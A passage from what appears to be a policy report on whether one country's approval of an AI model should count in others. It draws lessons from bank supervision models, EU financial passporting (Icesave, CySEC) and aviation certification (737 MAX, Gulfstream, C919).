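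Making the home authority pay for harm abroad might correct its bias, but it could also make the authority more reluctant to act. Calzolari and Loranth (2011), in *Regulation of multinational banks*, found this effect in a model where each supervisor tries to minimize the cost of repaying insured depositors. If a bank's foreign office is a branch, legally part of the bank, the home supervisor insures depositors in both countries. If it is a subsidiary, each supervisor insures only the depositors in its own country. The home supervisor is less willing to close the home bank when the foreign office is a branch, because it is responsible for both offices and closing one leaves less money to support the other. A risky bank may choose a branch to get this softer treatment.

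AI developers don't have offices whose assets cover each other's losses in this way, so the result doesn't apply to them. But an AI company can also arrange its legal structure with the regulators' likely reactions in mind.

Companies can also choose between countries, which can push standards down. Marquez and Dell'ariccia (2001) assumed in *Competition Among Regulators* that regulators care about both their own banks' profits and the safety of their banking systems. In their model, regulators acting separately set lower standards than a central regulator would, because each ignores how its own strictness benefits other countries.

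Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2006), in *Competition among regulators and credit market integration*, asked when countries would accept a common regulator. They found this more likely among similar countries, because a single standard suits very different countries badly. Every country will prefer the common regulator only if the common standard is higher than the strictest country's own standard. This suggests that the EU would have little reason to accept an American lead evaluator for AI that required less of developers than EU law does. An evaluator shared by the United States and China looks even less likely.

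Their third finding complicates the advice from Trager and colleagues to consider starting with a small group of countries and adding others. When more than two countries are financially integrated, a partial union may fail to form, which may prevent a wider agreement.

In *Supranational Supervision*, Beck and Wagner (2016) argue that shared supervision is more worthwhile when a bank's failure does a lot of damage across borders, and less so when the cost of failure varies greatly between countries. Minimum standards are a compromise that removes some of the cross-border damage while leaving countries room to differ. Beck and Wagner also found that national bias can make supervisors too lenient when they license a bank, a decision that resembles approving an AI model more than closing a bank does. Small countries can gain more than large ones from handing over control, even if they have little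 influence on the shared supervisor. That result favors a country like C joining such an arrangement, provided the authority really is shared, since a purely American authority would have the same national bias.

### The financial trilemma

Schoenmaker (2011), in *The Financial Trilemma*, argued that countries can have only two of three things: a stable financial system, banks integrated across borders, and national control of financial policy. He reasoned that rescuing a failing bank is worthwhile if the total benefit to all countries exceeds the cost. But if the home country has to pay alone, it will do so only if its own share of the benefit exceeds the whole cost.

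Suppose rescuing a bank would cost 60 and bring benefits of 100. Schoenmaker reported that in 2005 the largest American banks had on average 78% of their activity at home, against 53% for European banks. If benefits follow activity, an American government would gain 78 and pay for the rescue, while a European government would gain only 53 and let the bank close, even though Europe as a whole would have gained from the rescue.

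The countries could try to share the cost, but last-minute negotiations tend to raise too little money. Money and Banking's *The Other Trilemma* points out that regulators have neither the time nor the inclination to negotiate such deals during a crisis, so they have to agree beforehand. Schoenmaker saw two options for Europe. Countries could make foreign banks set up local subsidiaries with their own capital, which gives up some integration, or they could move supervision and rescue powers to the European level.

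The corresponding choice for AI would be among safe models, the same model in every country, and purely national approval. Although a failing model doesn't have to be rescued, someone has to pay for testing. Suppose that testing a model's filters in twenty languages would cost 6 and prevent harm worth 10, of which only 1 would fall in the home country. A home authority paying for the tests itself would skip them. Host countries could contribute, but they would have to agree on a budget before the developer filed, because a thirty-day comment period is too short to negotiate one.

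The problem is easier to solve for AI than for banks, however, because a government can charge a solvent AI company for twenty sets of tests, while a bank that needs rescuing has no money to pay for the rescue. Charging for tests still doesn't settle the harder question of what the home authority will do with a bad result from abroad.

### What carries over from banks to AI

The basic incentive carries over well to AI because AI authorities answer to national governments, the effects of their decisions cross borders, and companies have some choice about where to locate. An authority doesn't have to be completely selfish to have this bias. In Beck and colleagues' analysis, foreign shares push a supervisor's decisions in the same directions even if it weighs domestic groups unequally, as long as each group gets some weight.

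Beck and colleagues' model assumes that the supervisor learns the bank's chance of success before deciding, which is a much less plausible assumption for AI. They show that uncertainty wouldn't change the decision rule if the supervisor's errors were equally likely in either direction. Errors in AI testing may well lean toward understating danger, because testers who fail to draw out a dangerous ability can conclude that the model lacks it. A home authority might then approve too many models even if it were perfectly fair.

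It's also much harder to tell whether an AI authority has biased incentives than whether a bank supervisor does. Banks report how much of their lending and deposits is foreign, but nobody can say before a model's release what share of the fraud committed with it will happen in Brazil. And the theory assumes that a supervisor can step in before the damage is done, which may be impossible with an open-weight model.

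The case against home control may be weaker for very large harms than for smaller ones. If a model could cause a disaster everywhere, the home country would suffer too, so its authority would have strong reasons to refuse approval. The authority's bias toward home interests matters most for harm concentrated abroad, such as fraud in a language that few people at home speak or attacks on software used mainly in other countries. Rivalry could weaken this restraint, because a government that counts its lead over a competitor as a benefit may accept risks, even at home, that it would otherwise refuse.

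### One reviewer or three

Even a home authority that cared equally about everybody would make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misses a serious fault 30% of the time. If three reviewers are equally good and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. This is the strongest numerical argument against relying on one country.

The extra reviewers also block more safe models. If each of the three wrongly objects to a safe model 10% of the time, all three approve it 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time. If a single objection can block release, the other 27.1% of safe models are blocked. Requiring two objections reduces that to 2.8%, but 21.6% of serious faults then pass review.

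| Reviewers and rule | Faulty models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 10% |
| Three independent reviewers, any one can block | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| Three independent reviewers, two must object | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| Three reviewers with a shared blind spot, any one can block | 20.2% | 27.1% |

The value of giving three reviewers a veto depends on how many models are faulty and how much damage they do. If 10 of 100 models have a serious fault, one reviewer would release 3 of them and block 9 safe models. Three independent reviewers, each with a veto, would release about 0.3 faulty models and block about 24 safe ones. The extra vetoes are worthwhile only if releasing a faulty model does more than about 5.6 times as much damage as blocking a safe one. That seems plausible for a model that can break into hospital computer systems, and less so for one that sometimes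 gives poor cooking advice. In practice, a block might last only until the developer answers the objection, in which case blocking a safe model would do less damage.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the reviewers' errors are independent. Three authorities may read the same company report, run the same benchmark and use the same limited access to the model. Suppose their shared tests can't detect 20% of serious faults, and each reviewer independently misses 12.5% of the remainder. Each reviewer then misses 30% overall, and all three together still miss 20.2%, because adding reviewers who use the same tests doesn't help find the faults those tests can't detect.

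If the reviewers' mistaken objections remain independent, perhaps because each country objects on different local grounds, the reviewers still block 27.1% of safe models. Their vetoes now prevent only about one faulty release per hundred models, so the vetoes are justified only if releasing a faulty model does nearly 16 times as much damage as blocking a safe one. Shared evidence could also lead reviewers to make the same mistaken objections and so block fewer safe models.

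Country B's test of the filters in its own language is therefore more useful than another careful reading of A's report, because it can find faults that A's tests can't. The same reasoning is a problem for Belfield's suggestion that institutes specialize. If only one institute tests models for help with biological weapons and it misses 30% of serious faults, every country that relies on it will miss the same faults.

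## How does passporting work in finance, and where has it failed?

Banks have had the EU's financial passport since 1993, and investment firms have it too. It covers the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The home authority decides whether a firm may operate and then does most of the supervising, wherever the firm's customers live.

### From licence to first customer

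The Capital Requirements Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive 2013/36/EU*, 2013) sets the rules for banks. Its article numbers below follow the text as it stood at the end of 2020. MiFID II (European Parliament and Council, *Directive 2014/65/EU*, 2014) covers investment firms, such as brokers.

A firm first needs authorization from its home authority. Under MiFID II, the home authority can't grant it until fully satisfied that the firm meets every requirement, and the authorization is then valid throughout the EU. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates the EU's bank supervisors, called the decision the home authority's "sole responsibility" in *RTS on Passport Notifications* (2013). Host authorities don't vote on the decision or receive a draft to comment on.

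The bank then chooses how to reach customers abroad. It can open a branch, which is legally part of the bank, or it can sell services across the border without an office. Opening a branch takes four steps:

1. The bank notifies its home authority. It names the country, the planned business, the branch's structure, its address and its managers (Article 35).
2. The home authority has three months to send this information to the host, along with figures on the bank's capital. It can refuse only if it doubts the bank's administration or finances, and the bank can challenge a refusal in court.
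3. The host has two months to prepare its supervision and, if necessary, set conditions "in the interests of the general good" (Article 36).
4. The branch can open when the host replies or when the two months run out, so a host can't keep a bank out by not answering.

Selling across the border is quicker. Under Article 39, the bank tells its home authority which activities it plans, and the authority has one month to forward the notice to the host. The article gives the host no time to prepare and no chance to set conditions first. An AI developer that serves foreign users from its own servers would be in much the same position.

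MiFID II makes the same distinction, with Article 34 for services and Article 35 for branches. The home authority has the same three months to pass on the notice, according to the *Article 35* entry in the online rulebook of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EBA's counterpart for investment markets.

### What the host can still do

Once the bank is operating, the host has several powers under the Capital Requirements Directive:

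- It can require branches to report regularly on their activities (Article 40).
- If it finds that a bank is breaking the directive's rules or is likely to, it can tell the home authority, which must act without delay. If the home authority doesn't, the host can take the dispute to the EBA, which must make any decision within 24 hours (Article 41).
- It can punish breaches of its own general-good rules on its territory and stop the bank from starting new transactions there (Article 44).
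- In an emergency, it can take precautionary measures, such as suspending payments, before the home authority acts (Article 43).

The emergency power covers only financial instability that would seriously threaten depositors, investors or clients in the host country. The host can't favor its own residents over the bank's creditors elsewhere, and the measures lapse once the home country starts reorganizing the bank. Article 86 of MiFID II provides for precautionary measures against investment firms. Even so, the consultancy PwC concluded in *ESMA Review on the Supervision of Cross-Border Investment Services in the EU* that host authorities can see harm to their residents but have limited legal power to intervene.

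### Why governments accepted it

Passporting works partly because the supervisors share the same rules. German and Maltese supervisors both apply EU capital requirements, so the host supervisor only has to trust that the other authority applies them properly.

Governments also have ways to check that work. In a supervisory college, the home and host authorities of one firm meet to share information and coordinate. Some colleges are voluntary. In its *2025 ECON annual hearing* (2025), ESMA described coordinating voluntary colleges for large cross-border investment firms. ESMA can also organize a peer review, in which its staff and experts from other countries' regulators examine a national authority and read samples of its case files.

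Firms from outside the EEA get a weaker form of access called equivalence. The European Commission decides on its own whether another country's rules achieve the same results as EU rules, and can withdraw that decision. For investment firms, the access regime is in Articles 46 and 47 of a companion regulation to MiFID II, according to Asset Management Association Switzerland's *MiFID II*. Many firms evidently don't want to depend on equivalence. PwC notes that after Brexit many moved operations from Britain into EU countries to keep their access, although Britain had only just stopped applying EU rules. An EU decision to accept American tests of AI models would resemble equivalence more than a passport, because no shared law binds the EU and the United States.

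### Icesave

In October 2006 Landsbanki, one of Iceland's three big banks, began offering British savers an online account called Icesave. It ran Icesave through its London branch, although it already owned a British subsidiary, Heritable Bank. *Deposits in Financial Institutions in Branches Abroad* (2010), from the Icelandic parliament's Special Investigation Commission on the banking collapse, explains that Landsbanki used the branch to avoid British limits on how much money a subsidiary could pass to the rest of its group. Using a branch also made Iceland's regulator the main supervisor and Iceland's guarantee fund responsible for the deposits.

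Icesave had 32,013 accounts holding £774.5 million at the end of 2006. A year later it had more than 131,000 accounts, and deposits peaked at £4.9 billion in January 2008. By mid-2007, the London branch held £5.5 billion, including deposits from companies and institutions, while Iceland's central bank had only £1.2 billion in foreign currency reserves, too little to rescue the branch from a serious run. The inquiry found no sign that the growth in 2007 had led any Icelandic authority to act. The central bank had stopped collecting detailed figures on deposits by branch, which one of its governors later called a bad mistake.

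Under EEA rules, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) was responsible for supervising the liquidity of Landsbanki's British branch, meaning whether it had enough cash available to pay savers who wanted their money back. This was Britain's most useful power over the branch, but the FSA had granted Landsbanki a concession, valid until 2011, that left liquidity to the parent bank under Icelandic supervision.

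Between February 10 and April 22, 2008, savers withdrew almost £1 billion, about a fifth of the total. The FSA moved to end the concession and discussed transferring the accounts to Heritable, where the British guarantee scheme would cover them. Landsbanki proposed the transfer on April 4, but by April 24 it was describing the move as a medium- or longer-term plan. Its lawyers had estimated that the safest legal route would take six months, and a transfer would have stopped the bank from using the deposits elsewhere. In late May, the FSA and Landsbanki still hadn't agreed on new liquidity rules.

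The FSA finally imposed strict limits on October 3. According to the Financial Services Authority's *Notice of Rescission* (2010), it ordered Landsbanki to:

- hold cash in Britain equal to 10% of its instant-access deposits, and 20% by October 6
- put new deposits in a trust account
- keep its British assets in the country unless the FSA agreed otherwise
- cut Icesave's instant-access deposits to £1 billion by the end of the year

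Those limits might have kept the branch to a manageable size if the FSA had imposed them in early 2007, but by October 2008 the money was gone. On October 5 the FSA demanded £200 million by the next morning. Savers withdrew £318 million that weekend, Iceland's central bank declined to help, and the branch closed on the evening of October 6.

Two days later the British Treasury promised that no retail depositor would lose money, as the compensation scheme's *Icesave determination* records. The Treasury also used an anti-terrorism law to freeze Landsbanki's British assets. Britain had relied on Iceland's supervision and guarantee fund, but had to arrange protection for the savers itself.

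Landsbanki also took Icesave to the Netherlands in 2008, the year of the British run. The law firm CMS reports in *European court rules in favour of Iceland over Icesave* that the bank joined the Dutch guarantee scheme from May, which added to the minimum of 1.7 million krónur per depositor guaranteed by Iceland's fund. When the fund couldn't pay, the dispute went to the court for the EEA countries outside the EU. The court ruled that the deposit-guarantee directive didn't require Iceland itself to pay depositors in a systemic crisis of that size. According to a submission in the case, published by the EFTA Surveillance Authority, the guaranteed sums exceeded Iceland's annual tax revenues.

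The savers would have had better protection if their accounts had been in a subsidiary. Kaupthing, another of the three banks, moved similar British accounts into one after British media questioned Iceland's guarantee fund. By the end of September 2008, €4.2 billion of the €5.4 billion in these Kaupthing accounts was in subsidiaries, so the Icelandic fund was not responsible for it.

The EU created the EBA and ESMA in 2010, so a host in Britain's position could now get a ruling against a slow home authority within a day, but the ruling wouldn't supply the missing money. Some of the FSA's October measures might also be harder to defend under Article 43, because they reserved cash for the branch's depositors.

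### Cyprus and the other home supervisors

Icesave involved one bank and a financial crisis. ESMA's *Peer review on supervision of cross-border activities of investment firms* (2022) found a more routine weakness. It examined home authorities in Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Germany, Luxembourg, Malta and the Netherlands over the two years to August 2020. The authorities generally handled passport notices well but did much less to supervise what firms did with their passports. The Dutch regulator had notices from 167 investment firms but couldn't say how many were serving clients abroad.

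Cyprus was the worst case. Its regulator, CySEC, supervised 239 investment firms. Most were active abroad, and many aggressively marketed speculative products. CySEC had the equivalent of 13 full-time staff for ongoing supervision and enforcement. On average, one officer monitored 30 of the riskier firms. CySEC aimed to inspect every riskier firm each year but did not.

CySEC could be lenient even when it found serious problems. In one case it initially thought a firm with aggressive sales practices could comply only by ending almost all its calls to clients. It eventually settled for an internal auditor's report and a statement, signed by the whole board, that the firm now followed the rules.

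Other countries' regulators did complain, sending CySEC 372 requests in two years, while the other five authorities together received about 70. CySEC often answered late, sometimes only to ask for more information. A host's right to comment achieves little if the home authority has too few staff to handle the comments.

Germany's regulator, BaFin, was much larger but relied heavily on annual reports by outside auditors. More than 250 of the firms it supervised were active abroad, yet over the two years its own staff carried out only two supervisory exercises focused on cross-border business. Both started after other regulators or outsiders raised concerns.

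These supervisors had a weak incentive to look abroad, as the economic models of bank supervision predict, but they also had trouble seeing the harm there. Complaints from foreign clients arrived late, and local newspapers didn't cover problems in other countries. None of the six supervisors actively monitored firms' documents in languages other than its own or English. The Czech authority was least affected, because its firms worked mainly in Slovakia and its staff could read Slovak. A home authority that tested an AI model's filters only in English would have the same difficulty seeing harm abroad.

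### Did the review help?

In July 2026, ESMA's follow-up to its peer review reported notable progress in licensing, the use of data, and cooperation (ESMA, 2026). CySEC had recruited 32 more staff, according to CBN's *CySEC welcomes ESMA’s follow-up Peer Review Report*. It also introduced automated tracking of requests from other regulators, and its average response time improved significantly, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA publishes follow-up report to the Peer Review* (2026). Since 2025, authorities have used a new system more than 650 times to share information on whether people are fit to run financial firms.

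Progress elsewhere was less complete. BaFin set up a dedicated cross-border team, revoked licences and imposed large fines, but ESMA still wanted it to examine more high-risk firms on its own initiative. The Dutch regulator continued to judge firms' cross-border plans largely without documented criteria. The Commission has proposed expanding ESMA's powers, which PwC thinks could move some supervision from national authorities to the EU.

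The market also changed faster than ESMA could review it. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of foreign retail clients served from Lithuania rose from 500 to 2.5 million. Investment International's *Cross-border retail clients soar 39% in Europe as number of firms falls* attributes the increase to a single company. Lithuania wasn't one of the six countries ESMA had chosen to review. Popular AI models can gain foreign users at least as quickly, so a home authority that sizes its staff by last year's figures could end up with far too few people.

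### How much business causes trouble?

Most passported business seems to cause little visible trouble. According to ESMA's *Report On the 2024 Cross-border provision of investment services to retail clients* (2025), 370 firms served about 10.5 million retail clients in other EEA countries in 2024. These figures exclude branches and firms with 50 or fewer retail clients in any one host country. The firms received 10,968 complaints, or about 104 per 100,000 clients, up from 94 the year before. Many complaints were about customer service and administration rather than serious misconduct.

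Combining ESMA's client figures with the complaint counts in Investment International gives approximate rates for three of the main home countries:

| Home country | Clients abroad | Complaints | Complaints per 100,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | 3.6 million | 1,103 | 31 |
| Lithuania | 2.5 million | 1,562 | 62 |
| Germany | 2.0 million | 4,936 | 247 |
| All EEA countries | 10.5 million | 10,968 | 104 |

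Cyprus does surprisingly well here, given that it had several times as many complaints as the other five countries combined in the earlier review. Better supervision may be part of the reason, but the comparison is not very reliable. A single German firm accounted for 3,179 complaints, and some of Germany's increase may come from differences in how firms interpreted the reporting rules. The figures also don't measure how much money anyone lost.

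Complaint rates are even less useful for spotting a failure like Icesave. Its accounts topped British best-buy tables for much of 2007, so savers had little reason to complain until the bank was running out of cash. A low complaint rate would be reasonable evidence that home supervision was working for everyday harms, such as bad advice from a chatbot, but weak evidence about a model that might one day help somebody attack a power grid.

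### A passport for a firm

The most important difference for AI is that a financial passport covers a firm under continuous supervision, not a fixed product. The home authority can collect new data, inspect the firm, order changes and revoke the licence years after granting it. The firm can launch a new savings account without asking every country to approve it. A certificate for one version of an AI model does not cover the version the developer releases the following week.

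Licensing the developer would avoid that problem only if the home authority kept track of what the developer was doing. In 2004 Landsbanki told Iceland's regulator that its London branch would take wholesale deposits arranged through Heritable. Two years later the branch was collecting savings from the British public, and its licence was still valid.

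## How do aviation authorities accept each other's aircraft approvals?

Unlike financial regulators, which license firms, aviation authorities approve products. Their approval, called a type certificate, covers an aircraft's design, so the manufacturer can build hundreds of copies without repeating the design review. Under global rules based on the Chicago Convention of 1944, the country where a company designs an aircraft certifies it first and vouches for its safety. The home authority is the FAA for a Boeing and Transport Canada for a Bombardier. Other countries usually validate the home authority's decision, but they can refuse or ask for more data (Shepardson and Lampert, 2026, *Trump threatens Canada with aircraft tariffs, decertification over Gulfstream approvals*).

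Host countries repeat some of the work because their rules and conditions differ from the home country's. Transport Canada reviews foreign aircraft partly to make sure they can operate in Canada's climate, according to The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026). A fuel system that works well in Georgia might freeze in northern Canada, and the American engineers who approved it may have had little reason to worry about that.

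### Three routes between the United States and Europe

The FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* set out in detail how much a host may check. They put into practice a safety agreement between the United States and the EU, whose aviation safety agency is EASA. The current version, Revision 7, took effect in November 2023, and the two agencies amended it in June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*.

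The procedures depend on a judgment that the FAA's and EASA's certification systems are "sufficiently compatible". Each agency gives the other's certifications the same validity as its own. Each also recognizes the other's system for delegating work to private companies and individuals, so EASA accepts in advance that Boeing employees may have done some of the FAA's checking.

An approval can then take one of three routes:

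| Route | What takes it | What the host does | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Minor design changes, repair data, standard equipment, and other lower-risk changes that need no new certificate | Nothing, because the home approval counts directly | None needed |
| Streamlined validation | Lower-risk changes that need a new or revised certificate, and most new piston engines and propellers | Checks that the paperwork is complete and issues its own certificate | 15 working days for a design change, 20 for a new type |
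| Technical validation | New aircraft types, and changes that involve new technology, exemptions or subjects on the host's list of concerns | Examines particular areas and issues its own certificate | 10 working days to acknowledge the application, 30 to ask for missing information |

The home authority chooses the route. If the host thinks the home authority has treated a risky change as routine, the host must still process the application as classified and raise the disagreement later. Both agencies audit samples of past approvals to check how they were classified. The audits can change how the agencies classify future projects, but the host can't use them to question an existing safety approval unless it finds an unsafe condition.

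Technical validation is the only route on which the host's engineers examine the design before approving it. It usually has four steps:

1. The home authority sends an application that includes a compliance checklist, any exemptions it has granted and a brief description of novel or unusual features.
2. The host's engineers learn enough about the design to write a work plan, which states the host rules that apply and the areas they will examine.
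3. They examine those areas. In every other area, the home authority checks the design against the host's rules on the host's behalf.
4. The home authority certifies in writing that the design meets the host's rules, and the host issues its certificate.

The host can include an area in the work plan only if it fits a criterion in the procedures, such as new technology, a new exemption or a "safety emphasis item" (a subject the host has listed in advance). In December 2025, EASA (2025) added several items to its list for large American aircraft, including multicore processors and how manufacturers classify the danger of running off a runway. If a host includes an area outside the criteria, the home authority must challenge it.

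These limits save much duplicate work. They also make the host depend on the home authority's account of the design, because the host can't easily ask about a feature nobody has described to it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in 2017. The size and position of its engines affected how it handled, so Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS to make it handle like earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed about twelve minutes after taking off from Jakarta. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people.

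In June 2019 the FAA set up an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had certified the software. The panel's members came from ten regulatory bodies, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), came out that October, almost seven months after the aircraft was taken out of service.

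Much of the trouble came from the FAA's practice of letting some manufacturers' employees make certification decisions on its behalf, which is hard to avoid when the manufacturer knows the design best. AviationPros described Boeing as "effectively auditing its own design". Insurance Journal (2019) reported the panel's findings that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of the employees who held this authority. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) says the FAA's own staff had only limited involvement and didn't know enough about MCAS to properly assess how Boeing proposed to certify it.

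Foreign authorities were in a worse position because they relied on the FAA. The panel found that Boeing had withheld key information about the MAX from pilots and regulators, according to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019). If the FAA's staff didn't understand what MCAS could do, they couldn't warn other authorities about it. Several countries had approved the aircraft, and any that copied the FAA's decision repeated its mistake. John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, told The Canadian Press that Canada had essentially rubber-stamped the MAX.

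A closer foreign review might have helped. The first safety issue listed in the FAA's (2021) review of Boeing's fixes was that MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The second was that the software could reset and repeat its commands. An outside engineer could notice the reliance on one sensor without flying the aircraft, but would need accurate design documents and a reason to read that part of them.

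The industry was moving in the other direction at the time. In October 2017, Aviation Today (2017) described a new revision of the EU-US procedures as the latest effort to reduce unnecessary duplication between the two authorities. Before the crashes, this must have seemed like an easy way to save work.

### After the crashes

Host authorities became harder to satisfy. Shepardson and Lampert reported that European regulators delayed endorsing some American certification decisions and pressed for further design changes, causing tension with the FAA. Gradek said Canadian reviews now take longer. He said of American aircraft, "We basically want to go through it like a fine-tooth comb," and attributed the longer reviews partly to tighter rules after the crashes and partly to experienced staff retiring or moving to other jobs.

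The written procedures still aim to reduce the host's involvement. Revision 7, which took effect more than four years after the second crash, requires both authorities to measure that involvement. For each project that needs technical validation, the host records its working hours and the time from application to approval. For new aircraft types, it also records its flight-test hours and the number of new issues it raises. A joint board reviews the figures every year.

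Host authorities can review designs more strictly while duplicating less work if they spend the time they save on the riskiest designs. In a joint letter on simplified validation, the FAA and EASA agreed to rely more on each other for lower-risk projects so they could concentrate on innovative and higher-risk ones. However, governments may treat the reduced workload as a reason to cut staff, and then have too few engineers when a difficult design arrives.

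Published dates show how much validation times vary:

| Aircraft | Home approval | Host approval |
|---|---|---|
| Gulfstream G500 | United States, 2018 | Canada, February 15, 2026 |
| Gulfstream G600 | United States, 2019 | Canada, February 15, 2026 |
| Gulfstream G700 | United States, 2024 | Canada, February 23, 2026 |
| Gulfstream G800 | United States, April 2025 | Canada, February 23, 2026 |
| Bombardier Global 8000 | Canada, November 5, 2025 | United States, December 2025 |

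The FAA validated a Canadian business jet in under two months, while Gulfstream's applications for the G500 and G600 had been pending in Canada for about six years. That difference became the subject of a trade dispute.

### Gulfstream, Bombardier and a 50% tariff

According to Gradek, Transport Canada told Gulfstream that fuel systems on its latest jets could freeze in very cold places and at certain altitudes. The FAA had granted an exemption from its fuel-icing rule so that Gulfstream could certify the jets first and deal with the icing later. Transport Canada hesitated to grant a similar exemption, although EASA had certified the G800 in April 2025.

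On January 29, 2026, President Trump announced on social media that he was "decertifying" Bombardier's Global Express jets and all other aircraft made in Canada until Canada certified the Gulfstreams. He also threatened a 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft. American operators had 5,425 Canadian-built aircraft in service, including 150 Global Express jets and many of the regional airliners that American Airlines and Delta depend on.

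It was doubtful that Trump could carry out his threat to decertify Canadian-built aircraft. Shepardson and Lampert reported that the FAA appeared to have authority to revoke certificates only for safety reasons, not economic ones. Airline officials warned that if the United States could decertify aircraft for economic reasons, other countries would have the same powerful weapon. *Trump expands trade war with Canada, threatening 50% aircraft tariff* (Price and Gillies, 2026) quotes Gradek as saying, "Decertification for trade reasons does not happen." AVweb's *Transport Canada Validates Gulfstream G500, G600* reports that a White House official later said the administration wasn't seeking to decertify Canadian-built aircraft already in service.

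The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, made a milder version of the complaint. He questioned whether other countries put as many resources into reviewing American aircraft as the FAA put into reviewing theirs, and said he wanted "a level playing field", according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Backs Trump’s Attacks on Canada Over Airplane Certifications* (2026). His point about staffing was reasonable, because a host without enough engineers can keep a product out for years without finding anything wrong with it. The manufacturer may be unable to tell whether it faces a safety objection, a backlog or protectionism.

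Canada approved the G500 and G600 on February 15 without an announcement, and reporters took several days to find the documents (Vasile, *Canada Certifies Gulfstream G500, G600*). It approved the G700 and G800 eight days later, while the FAA's own icing condition was still open. Gulfstream had until the end of 2026 to prove that the fuel systems of those two jets worked properly where ice might form (Reynolds, 2026, *Canada approves latest Gulfstream business jets after Trump tariff threat*).

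Canada cleared four aircraft within four weeks of the threat, after holding up two of them for about six years. Its transport minister denied that political pressure had influenced the approvals, but the timing makes that difficult to believe. Canada's engineers may have received new evidence about the fuel systems, but if so, publishing it would have been the obvious way to answer the suspicion.

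The approvals didn't end the threats either. Trade talks between the countries collapsed in August, and on September 7 Trump declared that Bombardier could no longer sell in the United States. In October, before a campaign rally near Wichita, Kansas, where Bombardier has a plant, he said he would "take good care" of the company. Daleo (2026) notes in *Trump Reverses Course on Bombardier Threats* that Bombardier buys from about 2,800 suppliers across 47 American states, and that neither the decertification nor the sales ban ever took effect.

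Canada was better protected against American pressure than most host countries. It had a respected regulator, a clear legal right to refuse, and a manufacturer that supports thousands of American jobs, yet it approved the aircraft soon after the threat. A smaller country that refused an American AI model on safety grounds would have less to bargain with, and the US government could retaliate by restricting its access to other models.

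### Europe's review of the C919

The C919 is a single-aisle passenger jet made by the Chinese state company Comac to compete with the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737. China has certified it, and Chinese airlines have flown it for three years. EASA is still doing extensive testing of its own.

European test pilots were flying the C919 in Shanghai by January 2026. They put it into stalls and spins to test its structure and gather data to compare with the certification requirements. In July they were finishing the flights and had found "no major hardware risks", according to two unnamed sources in Chen (2026), *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet*. The flights are part of the third of EASA's four steps, and the sources warned that certification wasn't imminent. The aircraft was still awaiting approval on November 20, when Wu (2026), in *Beyond Western Validation*,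 described Western validation as a multi-year process.

EASA is also likely to get evidence from ordinary service. The first C919s went in for deep maintenance in June. *China's first C919s get critical 'C-checks' as European regulators watch* (Chen, 2026) reported that this work should provide data on the aircraft's long-term durability. A new design has no service record when its home authority first approves it, so a host authority that waits can learn things the home authority couldn't have known at the time.

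A slow review can hurt the host's own manufacturers, though. NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) reported that Europe's slow review of the C919 was said to be the reason for late deliveries of Airbus aircraft in China. If that is true, China was putting commercial pressure on a host authority, much as the United States had done to Canada a few months earlier. Europe hasn't approved the C919 in response, perhaps because it can withstand a long dispute better than Canada can.

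EASA's answer also matters to other countries. An executive at the group that owns Malaysia Airlines said Western certification would increase the C919's opportunities (Chen, 2026, *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred*). EASA's review can therefore serve as a second opinion for countries that couldn't review the aircraft themselves.

Some countries wait for European approval, while others rely on China's. Air China already flies the C919 to Mongolia, and airlines in Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam operate a smaller Comac jet, the C909.

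### What a host needs to do this well

A host needs its own engineers more than it needs a strong legal right to refuse. Canada had the right to refuse the MAX but apparently didn't examine it closely enough to find a reason to. EASA could send pilots to Shanghai because it employs people who know how to assess an unfamiliar aircraft. Without such people, a right of validation would mostly give a country like C the power to delay.

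The EU-US procedures also allow work-sharing, in which the host authority makes findings for both sides, for instance when the home authority is short of staff or the testing takes place in the host's territory. Country A could rely on B's tests of an AI model's filters in the same way.

The engineers then need more detailed evidence than the certificate provides. The application for technical validation includes drawings, exemptions and an explanation of how the manufacturer showed compliance with each rule. If the host wants more, it asks the home authority, which passes the request to the manufacturer. This works only while the home authority cooperates, and it may not always do so. In September 2026, for example, the White House asked that new AI models be kept from British testers. The host also has to run some tests of its own. Boeing's paperwork had satisfied the FAA, so a host that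 only read the same paperwork might well have missed the problem with MCAS too.

Finally, the product has to stay the same long enough for the host to examine it. The C919 that European pilots flew in Shanghai is the design that European airlines would buy. The G500 was still recognizably the same aircraft six years after Gulfstream applied. Canada could take that long because the aircraft would still be on sale when it finished, whereas an AI developer may replace a model within months.

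Schemes that adapt aircraft certification to AI, such as the one in *Certified Safe*, have to deal with that difference. The quicker routes offer little help with major releases. Under the EU-US criteria, a design change that involves new technology or a novel use of existing technology goes to technical validation, and a new frontier model would usually involve one or the other. A host applying those criteria would therefore have to use its slowest kind of review for frontier models, which developers replace fastest.

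## How does EU product law let one approval serve many countries?

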